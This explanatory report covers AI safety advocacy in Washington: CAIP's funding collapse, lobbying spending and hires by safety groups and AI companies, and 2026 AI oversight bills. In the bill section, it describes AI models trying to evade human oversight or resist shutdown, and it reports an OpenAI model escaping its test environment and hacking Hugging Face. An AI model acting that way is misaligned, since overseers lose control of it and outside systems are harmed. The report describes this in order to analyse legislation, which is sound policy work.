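CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI chief executives about their voluntary security commitments, and Green-Lowe saw similarities between the letter and CAIP's candidate survey. By May 2025 CAIP had submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defence authorisation and spending bills, some of which congressional offices had invited.

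Anyone can check the endorsements and press releases, but they show only that offices found CAIP useful as a supporter, not that CAIP changed any law. The three accepted edits would be better evidence of influence if someone outside CAIP could confirm them. Green-Lowe did not name any member who had agreed to sponsor the model bill.

### Why the money stopped

In 2024 several donors wrote CAIP six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. CAIP found hiring harder than fundraising, so Green-Lowe hired as fast as he could find good candidates. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month.

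Green-Lowe listed eight funders he had approached without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of which had supported AI safety work. None gave him a specific criticism. Some saw better uses for their money, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. The list may overstate how many funders considered CAIP and refused. It includes Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable projects, but someone replying for Manifund wrote that it had not spoken with CAIP before.

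CAIP's tax status also made it harder to fund. As a 501(c)(4), it couldn't offer donors a tax deduction, and donor-advised funds (accounts set aside for charity) generally give only to 501(c)(3)s. Green-Lowe estimated that about 40 per cent of CAIP's work would qualify as charitable. He had applied to set up a companion charity, and one donor had pledged money to it, but the IRS had not yet approved the application.

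He appealed to individuals instead. One reader gave $10,000, and Manifund offered to pass on at least $50,000 if donors gave that much through its site. This was not enough to cover costs of $1.6 million a year. Within weeks Green-Lowe was describing CAIP's strategy in the past tense.

### The argument over research and advocacy

Green-Lowe planned the appeal as the first of six posts, and he used the others to argue that funders were wrong to favor research over advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. AI companies keep most of the profit from releasing a model early, while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. He thought researchers had explained this problem well enough, and that fixing it now required political work rather than more papers.

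Some people thought advocates should wait until they knew which policies worked, had more political experience and had recruited more senior people. Green-Lowe answered that any rule requiring a company to get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model would be better than no rule, and that advocates would not gain experience by writing more papers.

He also offered a calculation. If a human life is worth $1 million, then a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth

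0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion,

which is far more than the rules would cost. The sum supports passing the law, if you accept the 0.1 per cent. It doesn't tell a funder what another million dollars for lobbyists would do to the chance of passing it, or how that compares with a million for research, and this was the actual dispute.

One commenter thought technical research on making AI safe was more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry that would soon raise hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe replied that he did not object to technical research and was only comparing policy research with advocacy. The commenter agreed.

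A tougher objection was that advocacy can backfire. Another commenter argued that advocates had worked so closely with the Biden administration that they had turned Republicans against ideas that used to be neutral. Green-Lowe thought the 2023 executive order had been a mistake for much the same reason. But Republican staffers he met in 2025 did not seem hostile to reducing catastrophic risk, and he concluded that advocates should insist on co-sponsors from both parties. Doing so would make advocacy safer, but it would not show that funders should pay for more of it.

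The most serious reply about CAIP came from a commenter who warned of adverse selection. Funders usually know things they can't publish, the commenter argued, so an outsider should be slow to fund a group that all the major funders have passed on. But another commenter, who had collaborated with CAIP, called the team highly competent and well connected. A third, who worked in government relations but had never worked with CAIP or promoted its bill, thought the team strong and wondered whether press coverage tying AI safety groups to their donors had scared funders off. A fourth suggested, without being confident of it, that some funders held stakes in AI companies and so preferred groups that wouldn't slow those companies down.

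No funder published its reasons for turning CAIP down. The closest thing in Green-Lowe's posts is a 2023 remark by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who "tentatively" thought some policies would improve the odds of a good outcome. The remark was not about CAIP, but it may help explain why a funder would hesitate to pay for lobbying. By 2025, Green-Lowe considered Muehlhauser's view far too cautious.

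### Was it the bill, the organisation or the funders?

The bill's ambition probably kept CAIP from finding a sponsor. A member who introduced it would have had to defend a new agency, long prison terms and a provision for bypassing Congress. Green-Lowe himself thought that any binding requirement on American developers was at the edge of what Congress would discuss. The bill's ambition explains the loss of funding much less well, because donors were generous in 2024, when the bill was at its most sweeping, and the money had dried up by the time CAIP published a milder one.

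Some evidence suggests that CAIP was not very good. Its early staff turned over quickly, and it had few results that outsiders could verify. It also grew to ten staff on the expectation that donors would keep giving, and by May 2025 it had no guaranteed income and barely a month's reserves. Green-Lowe did not accept that this was poor planning. The funders' refusals are also evidence against CAIP, but weaker evidence than their number suggests, because funders in a small field talk to one another and a few unfavourable opinions can reach all of them. It would be unfair to fault a young group for failing to pass a major law in two years.

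It seems likely that some donors lost faith in politics around the time control of Washington changed, and that CAIP suffered more than other groups because it also had a poor reputation with funders and little money in reserve. A general dislike of lobbying seems a less likely explanation. It fits some of what funders told Green-Lowe, but donors had backed CAIP's lobbying a year earlier, and other advocacy groups were not in such trouble in 2025. Because the criticism of CAIP remains private, it is impossible to judge how much of its poor reputation it deserved.

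CAIP had planned to have a bill and good contacts ready for when a disaster or a public movement pushed Congress to act. Green-Lowe believed advocates had wasted such a moment in the spring of 2023 because they had neither. Members of Congress have since introduced narrower bills with some of the same ideas. One, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Another, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The text of that bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), is dated 22 July 2026, more than a year after CAIP's appeal for money.

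## Which AI safety groups lobby now, whom do they hire and what do they spend?

CAIP reported $531,720 in federal lobbying from 2024 to the middle of 2025, according to Legis1. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also opened in Washington in 2023, outlasted CAIP and had reported about $2.8 million by early 2026. ARI has its own lobbyists, has hired four outside firms and chose a former congressman as its president. Even so, Meta spends more on lobbying in one quarter than ARI did in its first two years.

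### The groups

| Group | What it is | First federal registration | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) in Washington | March 2024 | $2.81 million from April 2024 to early 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Social welfare arm of the Center for AI Safety | September 2023 | |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Non-profit led by Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist | | |
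| ControlAI | Non-profit founded in Britain that briefs lawmakers there and in the US | | |
| Encode | Youth advocacy group, formerly Encode Justice | | |
| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3) that published the 2023 pause letter | | |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 501(c)(3) in California whose leaders want an international halt to work on superintelligence | | |
| Palisade Research | 501(c)(3) that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour | | |

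A blank cell means the figure is missing, not that it is zero. For example, Legis1 names Palisade Research among the organisations lobbying on AI governance. Other groups may do a lot of work in Congress without having to register.

Funders hire lobbyists too. Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an affiliate of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026. Each listed $110,000 in spending with the firm Kyle House Group, but neither gave an issue area, according to Legis1. Coefficient Giving also gives heavily to global health, so counting this money as AI lobbying would be a mistake.

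### Whom ARI hired

The filings of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) show most clearly what kind of person an AI safety group hires. ARI's report for the third quarter of 2024 listed two lobbyists on its own staff (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). Neil Hill Global Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* shows that ARI later added two more through an outside firm. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists others.

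| Person | Earlier government posts | Role at or for ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson | Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, 2001–2005 | President |
| Douglass Calidas | Chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar; chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin; investigator for the Senate Finance Committee | Staff lobbyist |
| Satya Thallam | Chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee; senior counsellor at the White House budget office | Staff lobbyist |
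| Jonathan Hale | General counsel to Senator Maria Cantwell; senior counsel on the Senate Commerce Committee | Outside lobbyist |
| Narda Jones | Senior legislative counsel to Cantwell; technology adviser on the Senate Commerce Committee; chief of staff of the Federal Communications Commission | Outside lobbyist |
| Patrick Hayes | Chief of staff to Manchin; staff director of the Senate Democrats' outreach committee | Outside lobbyist |
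| Lisa Kountoupes | White House liaison to the House | Outside lobbyist |

The filings contain little detail about what these lobbyists were supposed to achieve. In 2024, Calidas and Thallam each lobbied the House and Senate on the same subjects: the "responsible governance" of AI, and AI provisions in a spending bill that covers the Commerce Department, which then housed the government's AI Safety Institute. The registration for Hale and Jones lists their subject as "Regulation of artificial intelligence".

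ARI probably wanted Hale and Jones for their Senate experience. Both worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's AI legislation, and for Cantwell, its senior Democrat. Their registration took effect in November 2025, when the committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, was pushing for a federal law to override state AI laws. A lobbyist who has negotiated bills for Cantwell's side of the committee can probably guess which compromises her current staff would accept.

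The registration lists at least two congressional posts each for Hale and Jones, as well as technology policy work for Jones, so ARI may well have wanted both access and technical expertise. Legis1 wrongly described the two as having no congressional experience, and inferred that ARI was relying on technical expertise rather than on former officials' access.

Every senator in the table was a Democrat when these people worked for them. This is a weakness for ARI, because Republicans have controlled both chambers since January 2025 and ARI needs a Republican chair to schedule a markup. ARI may still have Republican contacts, since the table is not its full roster and it has also paid two other firms, Mindset Advocacy and Navigators Global. CAIP, with a much smaller team, had one former aide from each party.

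Companies hire the same kind of people, often more senior ones. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator from Arizona, and Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana, co-chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. Sinema left the Senate in January 2025, so she can't lobby Congress until January 2027, but she can lead a coalition in the meantime.

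### What the companies spend

In 2023, Meta and Google were already spending millions of dollars a quarter on lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic had barely started. OpenAI spent $380,000 that whole year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), and Anthropic spent $210,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

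| Company | Q3 2023 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.1m | $7.1m | $5.99m | $5.9m |
| Google | $3.0m | $2.9m | $3.57m | |
| Anthropic | at least $0.05m | $1.56m | $1.97m | $2.11m |
| OpenAI | | $1.02m | $1.2m | $1.53m |

The 2023 column comes from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). The first-quarter 2026 figures for Meta and Google come from Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), and those for the other two come from Fortune (2026). Most of the second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) covers the third-quarter filings of Anthropic and OpenAI.

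Meta spent only about 16 per cent more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2023. Anthropic's spending rose nearly sixfold in eighteen months, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the growth has come from companies that had little or no Washington operation when the open letters came out.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax-code definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

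Different definitions make the three figures hard to compare, but they don't explain why POGO's total is larger than their sum. POGO may have counted some fees twice by adding the income that outside lobbying firms reported from the same clients. Its total of about $37 million since the beginning of 2024 could have the same problem. The upward trend is real either way, since it also appears in the companies' own reports.

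### How much more does Meta spend than ARI?

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. ARI's $2.81 million probably covers the seven quarters from April 2024 to the end of 2025. On that assumption:

- Meta: $26.29 million ÷ 4 = $6.57 million a quarter
- ARI: $2.81 million ÷ 7 = $0.40 million a quarter
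- 6.57 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 16

So Meta spent about 16 times as much as ARI. The ratio could be higher, because Legis1 does not make clear whether its total for ARI counts outside fees twice. If it does, removing the $980,000 listed as payments to three firms lowers ARI's average to about $0.26 million a quarter and raises the ratio to 25. The $230,000 ARI reported for the 2024 quarter described above is closer to this lower average, but its spending may have grown since then.

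Even the lower average is slightly more than $1 million a year, the most a charity can spend on lobbying under the numerical test, so ARI's 501(c)(4) status matters in practice.

Meta's lobbyists work on privacy, encryption, child safety and energy as well as AI, and companies don't have to report how much they spend on each. A ratio of 16 or 25 therefore doesn't mean that Meta lobbies 16 or 25 times as hard against AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That estimate has the same limitation, because it includes the full value of lobbying reports that mention AI alongside other issues. The head of one lobbying firm told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client," because AI now affects every client.

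The ratio also leaves out spending that doesn't appear in lobbying filings. The defence company TurbineOne pays the firm Forbes Tate for advice on AI messaging, but Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fees. Safety groups benefit from the same gap in disclosure rules when they pay for research, polls and briefings.

The companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI oversight and is tied to three election committees, so Steinhauser exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The group says it has raised $80 million in all, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is election money, and it is much more than any safety group reports spending on lobbying.

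The companies' filings don't show which side they are on either. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on child safety, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity, while OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

### More than 3,500 AI lobbyists

The number of lobbyists shows a similar pattern to spending. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI regulation, searched House disclosure data for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reported that 3,570 lobbyists worked on at least one of these topics in 2025. That was 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022.

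A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in the year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Many of the 3,570 represent hospitals, retailers, banks or film companies that have some interest in AI, and they may never have discussed catastrophic risk. The search also misses some lobbyists, such as those who worked on data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure" in their reports.

Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 pairings, or 82 per cent. The other 1,094 involved non-corporate clients, which include universities and unions as well as advocacy groups, so the AI safety groups' share is much smaller than 18 per cent. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Meta 55 and Google 45. ARI listed two in-house lobbyists in late 2024, plus those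 at its outside firms.

Public Citizen's counts suggest that a legislative assistant who handles AI is likely to hear from many corporate lobbyists for each one from a safety group. Public Citizen also argues that this surge of lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but the counts can't prove that. Congress passes few bills on any subject, and companies would also hire more lobbyists if they expected it to start regulating AI.

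OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 774 clients lobbying on AI in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*. Public Citizen's broader search found more than 1,000. OpenSecrets also counted more than 3,500 reports that mention AI, a figure that is close to Public Citizen's number of lobbyists only by coincidence.

### What is a former staffer's connection worth?

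A group this outnumbered has good reason to hire people whose calls get returned. Former staff know particular people in Congress, and they also know the subject and the procedure. The value of their contacts is hard to separate from the value of their knowledge, but two studies by economists tried.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examined how lobbyists' revenue changed after the member of Congress they had once worked for left office. A senator's retirement doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about health policy or the Senate's rules, so if the lobbyist's revenue suddenly drops, the likely reason is that the connection to the senator has lost its value.

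Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent, or roughly $180,000 a year for a typical lobbyist in the study, when the senator they had once worked for left office. The drop was immediate and lasting. It was larger when the senator had been more senior or sat on more powerful committees, which fits the idea that clients were paying for access to power. The drop for former aides to House members was smaller and statistically weaker.

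The 24 per cent is an average for one lost connection. Part of the other 76 per cent of a lobbyist's revenue may come from connections to other members, or to former colleagues who now work in other offices, rather than from expertise.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used a different test. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, then looked at which subjects the lobbyist worked on after the politician moved to a new committee. A lobbyist who sells access should follow the politician to the new committee's subjects, while one who sells expertise in health care should keep lobbying about health care.

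The study found that lobbyists tended to follow the politicians, but that politicians also listened to a group of specialists even across party lines, so expertise also mattered. Connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did. One weakness of the study is that it uses donations to measure connections, and a lobbyist may donate to get to know a politician rather than because the two already know each other.

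### Do these results apply to non-profits?

The economists' findings apply most directly to the outside firms that ARI hires. One of them, Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, received $600,000 from ARI and sells its services in the market the economists studied. If commercial clients pay extra for connections, ARI probably does too.

Calidas and Thallam were salaried ARI staff who brought in no fees, so the 24 per cent figure has no direct equivalent for them, but the reason behind it may still apply. Manchin, for whom both Calidas and Hayes had worked, left the Senate in January 2025. ARI could no longer benefit from their connection to his office, but it kept whatever they had learned there and any friendships with aides who moved to other offices. It also still had Calidas's connection to Klobuchar, who remained in the Senate.

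The second study applies less well to AI safety groups. It measures connections by campaign donations, and a safety group's lobbyists may give less to campaigns than commercial lobbyists do. The lobbyists it covers also mostly worked on long-established subjects, on which congressional offices have plenty of experts to call. AI expertise is scarcer on Capitol Hill, so a safety group's specialists may plausibly get a better hearing than the study suggests, though neither study tested this.

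More importantly, both studies measure what clients pay, not whether they get the laws they want. A company may be satisfied if its lobbyist warns it early about a bill or gets one sentence changed, but a group that wants binding rules for AI developers needs a sponsor, a committee chair's support and 60 Senate votes. CAIP's two former House aides helped it get meetings, but apparently not a sponsor for its model bill.

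## What makes an AI safety bill usable by a congressional office?

CAIP's model bill would have saved a willing sponsor months of drafting, but CAIP never announced a sponsor. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), University of Michigan professors Hall and Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly give free labour and expertise to lawmakers who already agree with them, and seldom change lawmakers' minds or buy their votes. Their theory helps explain why finished bill text is valuable to some offices and useless to most.

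### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff wanted to explain some odd facts about lobbying. Researchers had found since the 1960s that lobbyists spend most of their effort on lawmakers who already support them. Evidence that campaign money buys votes was mixed. In one careful study, farm groups appeared to buy votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by just $180. Think tanks with no campaign money or mass membership still got meetings, and some offices sought them out.

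Their explanation is that influencing policy takes work, and members don't have enough time or staff to do it on every subject they care about. A lobbyist specialises in a few subjects and can supply policy analysis, intelligence about what other members will do, and labour such as writing amendments and speeches.

Suppose an office has 50 hours a week for legislation and spends 10 of them on AI (the numbers are invented). A lobbyist gives it a finished speech that saves 10 hours. The office can now do the equivalent of 60 hours of work, and if it keeps the same priorities, 12 of those hours will go to AI and 48 to everything else. So 8 of the 10 hours the lobbyist saved will go to other subjects. Economists call this kind of help a simple grant.

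Hall and Deardorff thought most lobbying was closer to a matching grant, in which the office gets more help the more of its own time it puts in. If the lobbyist adds one hour for every hour the office spends on AI, the office's choices become

A/2 + O = 50,

where A is the total hours of work on AI and O is the hours spent on everything else. An hour of AI work now costs the office only half an hour. If it still puts in 10 hours of its own, AI gets 20. If the bargain tempts it to put in 15, AI gets 30 and everything else falls from 40 to 35. Hall and Deardorff had something like this in mind when they described a member who likes a lobbyist's idea for an amendment and tells an assistant to drop what he is doing and work on it.

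A model bill works like a matching grant, because the office still has to check the text, take it through the Legislative Counsel, answer colleagues' questions and find co-sponsors. Only an office that already cares about the subject will do all that. The theory therefore predicts that a group will take its text to its strongest allies, especially those who can get the most done, such as committee leaders and members of the majority party. It will leave opponents alone and try to persuade undecided members mainly when they have weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. No AI safety bill introduced in the summer of 2026 was near such a vote at the time, so one committed member on the right committee was more useful to a group than meetings with dozens of undecided members.

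The theory also fits what happened to Akash in 2023, when staffers kept asking whether he had brought draft legislation. They were already convinced that AI mattered but lacked text to work with. It fits CAIP's experience too, because a sponsor would have had to defend the bill's prison terms and new agency, which would have taken about as much work as the draft saved.

Hall and Deardorff offered hypotheses for others to test, and their theory is about whom lobbyists help, not which bills pass. It also assumes that the group and the member want the same thing. They acknowledged that the two may share a goal but differ over the policy, which gives a lobbyist some reason to slant the advice. This is a real danger with draft legislation, because two people who both want "independent audits" can mean very different things by the term.

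### Five proposals from 2026

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Status | Known role of safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Nathaniel Moran (R), George Whitesides (D) | Make developers report dangerous AI behaviour and capabilities | Introduced 25 June | Endorsement |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down | Introduced 23 July | Endorsement, polling |
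| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) and two more from each party | Combine AI audits, limits on state laws, research and workforce measures | Discussion draft | Sponsors invited public comment |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The same six members | Require transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced 23 July | Comments from unnamed advocates |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (D) | Create an agency to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced | None established |

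Obernolte and Trahan released a draft and then introduced a bill with a different text, although news reports disagree about whether they went beyond the draft. They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft for public comment, as Zweifel-Keegan described in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner. It leaves out the rest of the draft, including job training and higher fines for AI-assisted fraud.

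The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, on the day its sponsors introduced it. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed no further action. The Incident Reporting Act went to Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ethanelasky (2026) called the Sanders–Casar bill the only current bill with substantially higher ambitions, and linked to a Sanders press release announcing it.

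### Who has to do what?

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department decide which companies it covers. The department would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds". The sponsors avoid an argument over numbers, but no company can tell from the text whether the law would apply to it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses dollar thresholds to define which companies it covers. A company must offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

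The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model by the time it releases it, and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it follows the plan.
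- If revenue exceeded $5 billion and spending reached $10 billion, the developer must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", or IVO, to judge at least every six months whether its safeguards are good enough.

These thresholds are political as well as technical. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, praised the bill for sparing start-ups. But the bill lets Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

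A ban on superintelligence is harder to define. Officials would need a test for a kind of system that nobody has built, and they would have to apply it before anyone builds one.

A bill also has to specify what the company must do. In the invented incident-reporting bill, the Legislative Counsel's lawyers asked what an "incident" was and whether a near miss counted. Moran's bill covers both points. A developer would have seven days to report, for example, a model that tries to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, a credible attempt to steal a model's weights, or a capability that could materially help someone build a biological weapon. A serious near miss counts if only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented the harm. Behaviour an evaluator deliberately provokes generally doesn't count, unless it suggests the model would do the same in normal use.

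An exception like that could keep the Kill Switch Act from covering the kind of incident it is meant to address. Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addressed the July incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But the bill lets the government order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", and the definition excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the escape was part of a test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the model got out. A sponsor would want to settle that before a court had to, and a lobbyist with technical knowledge could suggest a sentence that covers tests that affect outside systems.

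The three House bills also set different deadlines. If all three passed as written, a company could have to report the same incident to Commerce within 72 hours under one law and within seven days under another, and to Homeland Security within 15 days.

### Which agency, with what powers and whose money?

All three House bills that have been introduced use existing departments, though the FRONTIER Act would add an under secretary for AI security within Commerce. CAIP's model bill and the Sanders–Casar bill would each create an agency, so their supporters have to win an argument about the size of government as well as one about AI.

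The Incident Reporting Act allows fines of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using the reports to regulate or punish the company, except for breaking the reporting law itself. This protection should make companies more willing to report, but a regulator who learns of a serious failure from a report must find independent evidence before penalising the company for it. The government may still act on the report to prevent harm.

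The Kill Switch Act is much tougher on a company that disobeys a shutdown order. The fine could reach $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days, which is more than the $500 million in annual revenue that brings a company under the bill. A company may ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but must comply in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act generally allows fines of up to $1 million a day. It also lets the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for an incident.

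Cost gets the least attention. Neither the Incident Reporting Act nor the Kill Switch Act provides funding, so Commerce and Homeland Security would have to do the work with their existing budgets unless Congress funded it separately. Leaving money out removes one reason to vote no, but a department without engineers can't do much with a seven-day report about a model's cyber capabilities. The Great American AI Act would have given Commerce's AI testing centre $100 million a year, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The FRONTIER Act charges large developers fees to pay for registering them.

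### Which committee, and whose names?

In June 2026, House members introduced two bills on reporting AI problems within a week of each other. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which would assign a voluntary programme to a standards institute within the Commerce Department, went to the Science Committee. Moran's bill, which would impose a duty on companies, went to Energy and Commerce. Both bills give the work to Commerce, so whether the scheme was voluntary or mandatory may have affected the committee referrals more than the choice of agency did.

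The Science Committee has moved quickly on voluntary reporting before. In September 2024 it approved an earlier bill by voice vote five days after its introduction, according to Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), but the bill did not become law. A group that wants a binding duty has to weigh a weaker bill that can clear committee against a stronger one that may never get a markup.

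Moran introduced the Incident Reporting Act alone. Whitesides, a California Democrat, joined him on 20 August, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The Kill Switch Act had a sponsor from each party from the start. The FRONTIER Act had three from each, and four of the six sit on Energy and Commerce. By Hall and Deardorff's reasoning, those four are the best allies among these sponsors. But neither Obernolte nor Trahan has a leadership role on the committee, as Zweifel-Keegan noted, so they can press for a markup but can't schedule one.

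Sanders and Casar have no such position. Sanders caucuses with the Democrats, who are in the minority in both chambers, and neither he nor Casar gives the bill a Republican sponsor. The bill could still be useful to groups that want a ban, since it gives them actual legislation to ask members about and may make an audit requirement look moderate. But a staffer whose boss wants to pass something this year would choose one of the other bills.

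The FRONTIER Act is more complete than the Incident Reporting Act or the Kill Switch Act, and better placed in committee. It is also much longer, so opponents have more to object to. ArcaMax reported in June that NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the earlier draft but complained of its "aggressive" audit rules. The two shorter bills give an office less to defend, and either would be easier to attach to the defence authorisation.

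### What did the safety groups contribute?

The public evidence shows that safety groups endorsed these bills, gave some help with publicity and offered some comments on drafts, but not that they wrote any of the bills.

*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, a release from Moran's office, includes endorsements of the bill from the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group. Both groups also endorsed the Kill Switch Act, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Such a poll is a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense because it gives Lieu an argument to use on colleagues and his staff didn't have to commission it.

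An endorsement is little evidence of how much a group worked on a bill. The group may have spent months on the text before supplying a quote, or it may have first seen the bill the day before endorsing it. Offices also have little reason to credit an outside author, since opponents could then attack the bill as the work of lobbyists.

The evidence that AI safety groups influenced the FRONTIER Act is slightly better. Scott Peters, one of its Democratic sponsors, said in the release from Obernolte's office that input from "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" had improved the bill after the discussion draft. He didn't name any groups or changes, and "civil society" could as easily mean a civil rights organisation.

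The idea of incident reporting has a clearer connection to a safety group. In June 2024, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. Two of its four writers, Satya Thallam and Doug Calidas, lobbied for Americans for Responsible Innovation that year. The voluntary bill that cleared the Science Committee came three months later. The timing suggests a link, but reporting schemes are common in other industries, and a staffer could have had the idea independently. Showing that the bill drew on *Message Incoming* would take shared wording or confirmation from someone involved.

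### How can anyone detect borrowed text?

Computers can search bills for shared wording. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) did this for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*. They compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one reportedly from the software company Workday, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group known for supplying model bills to state legislators.

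Their program split every text into sentences and ignored those with fewer than ten words. It then scored each pair of sentences by how many characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other, looking for the best-matching stretch. Take two invented sentences:

- "A developer shall report an incident to the Secretary within 7 days."
- "A developer shall report an incident to the Secretary within 15 days."

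They score about 97 per cent. Pham and colleagues counted a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 per cent or more against it.

By that test, 12 bills resembled the Lawyers' Committee's model, nine resembled Workday's and four resembled ALEC's. Five of the 12 were in Congress. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, followed the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security. The method also identified five of the six state bills that journalists at The Record had linked to Workday's model, plus one in Oklahoma that they had not.

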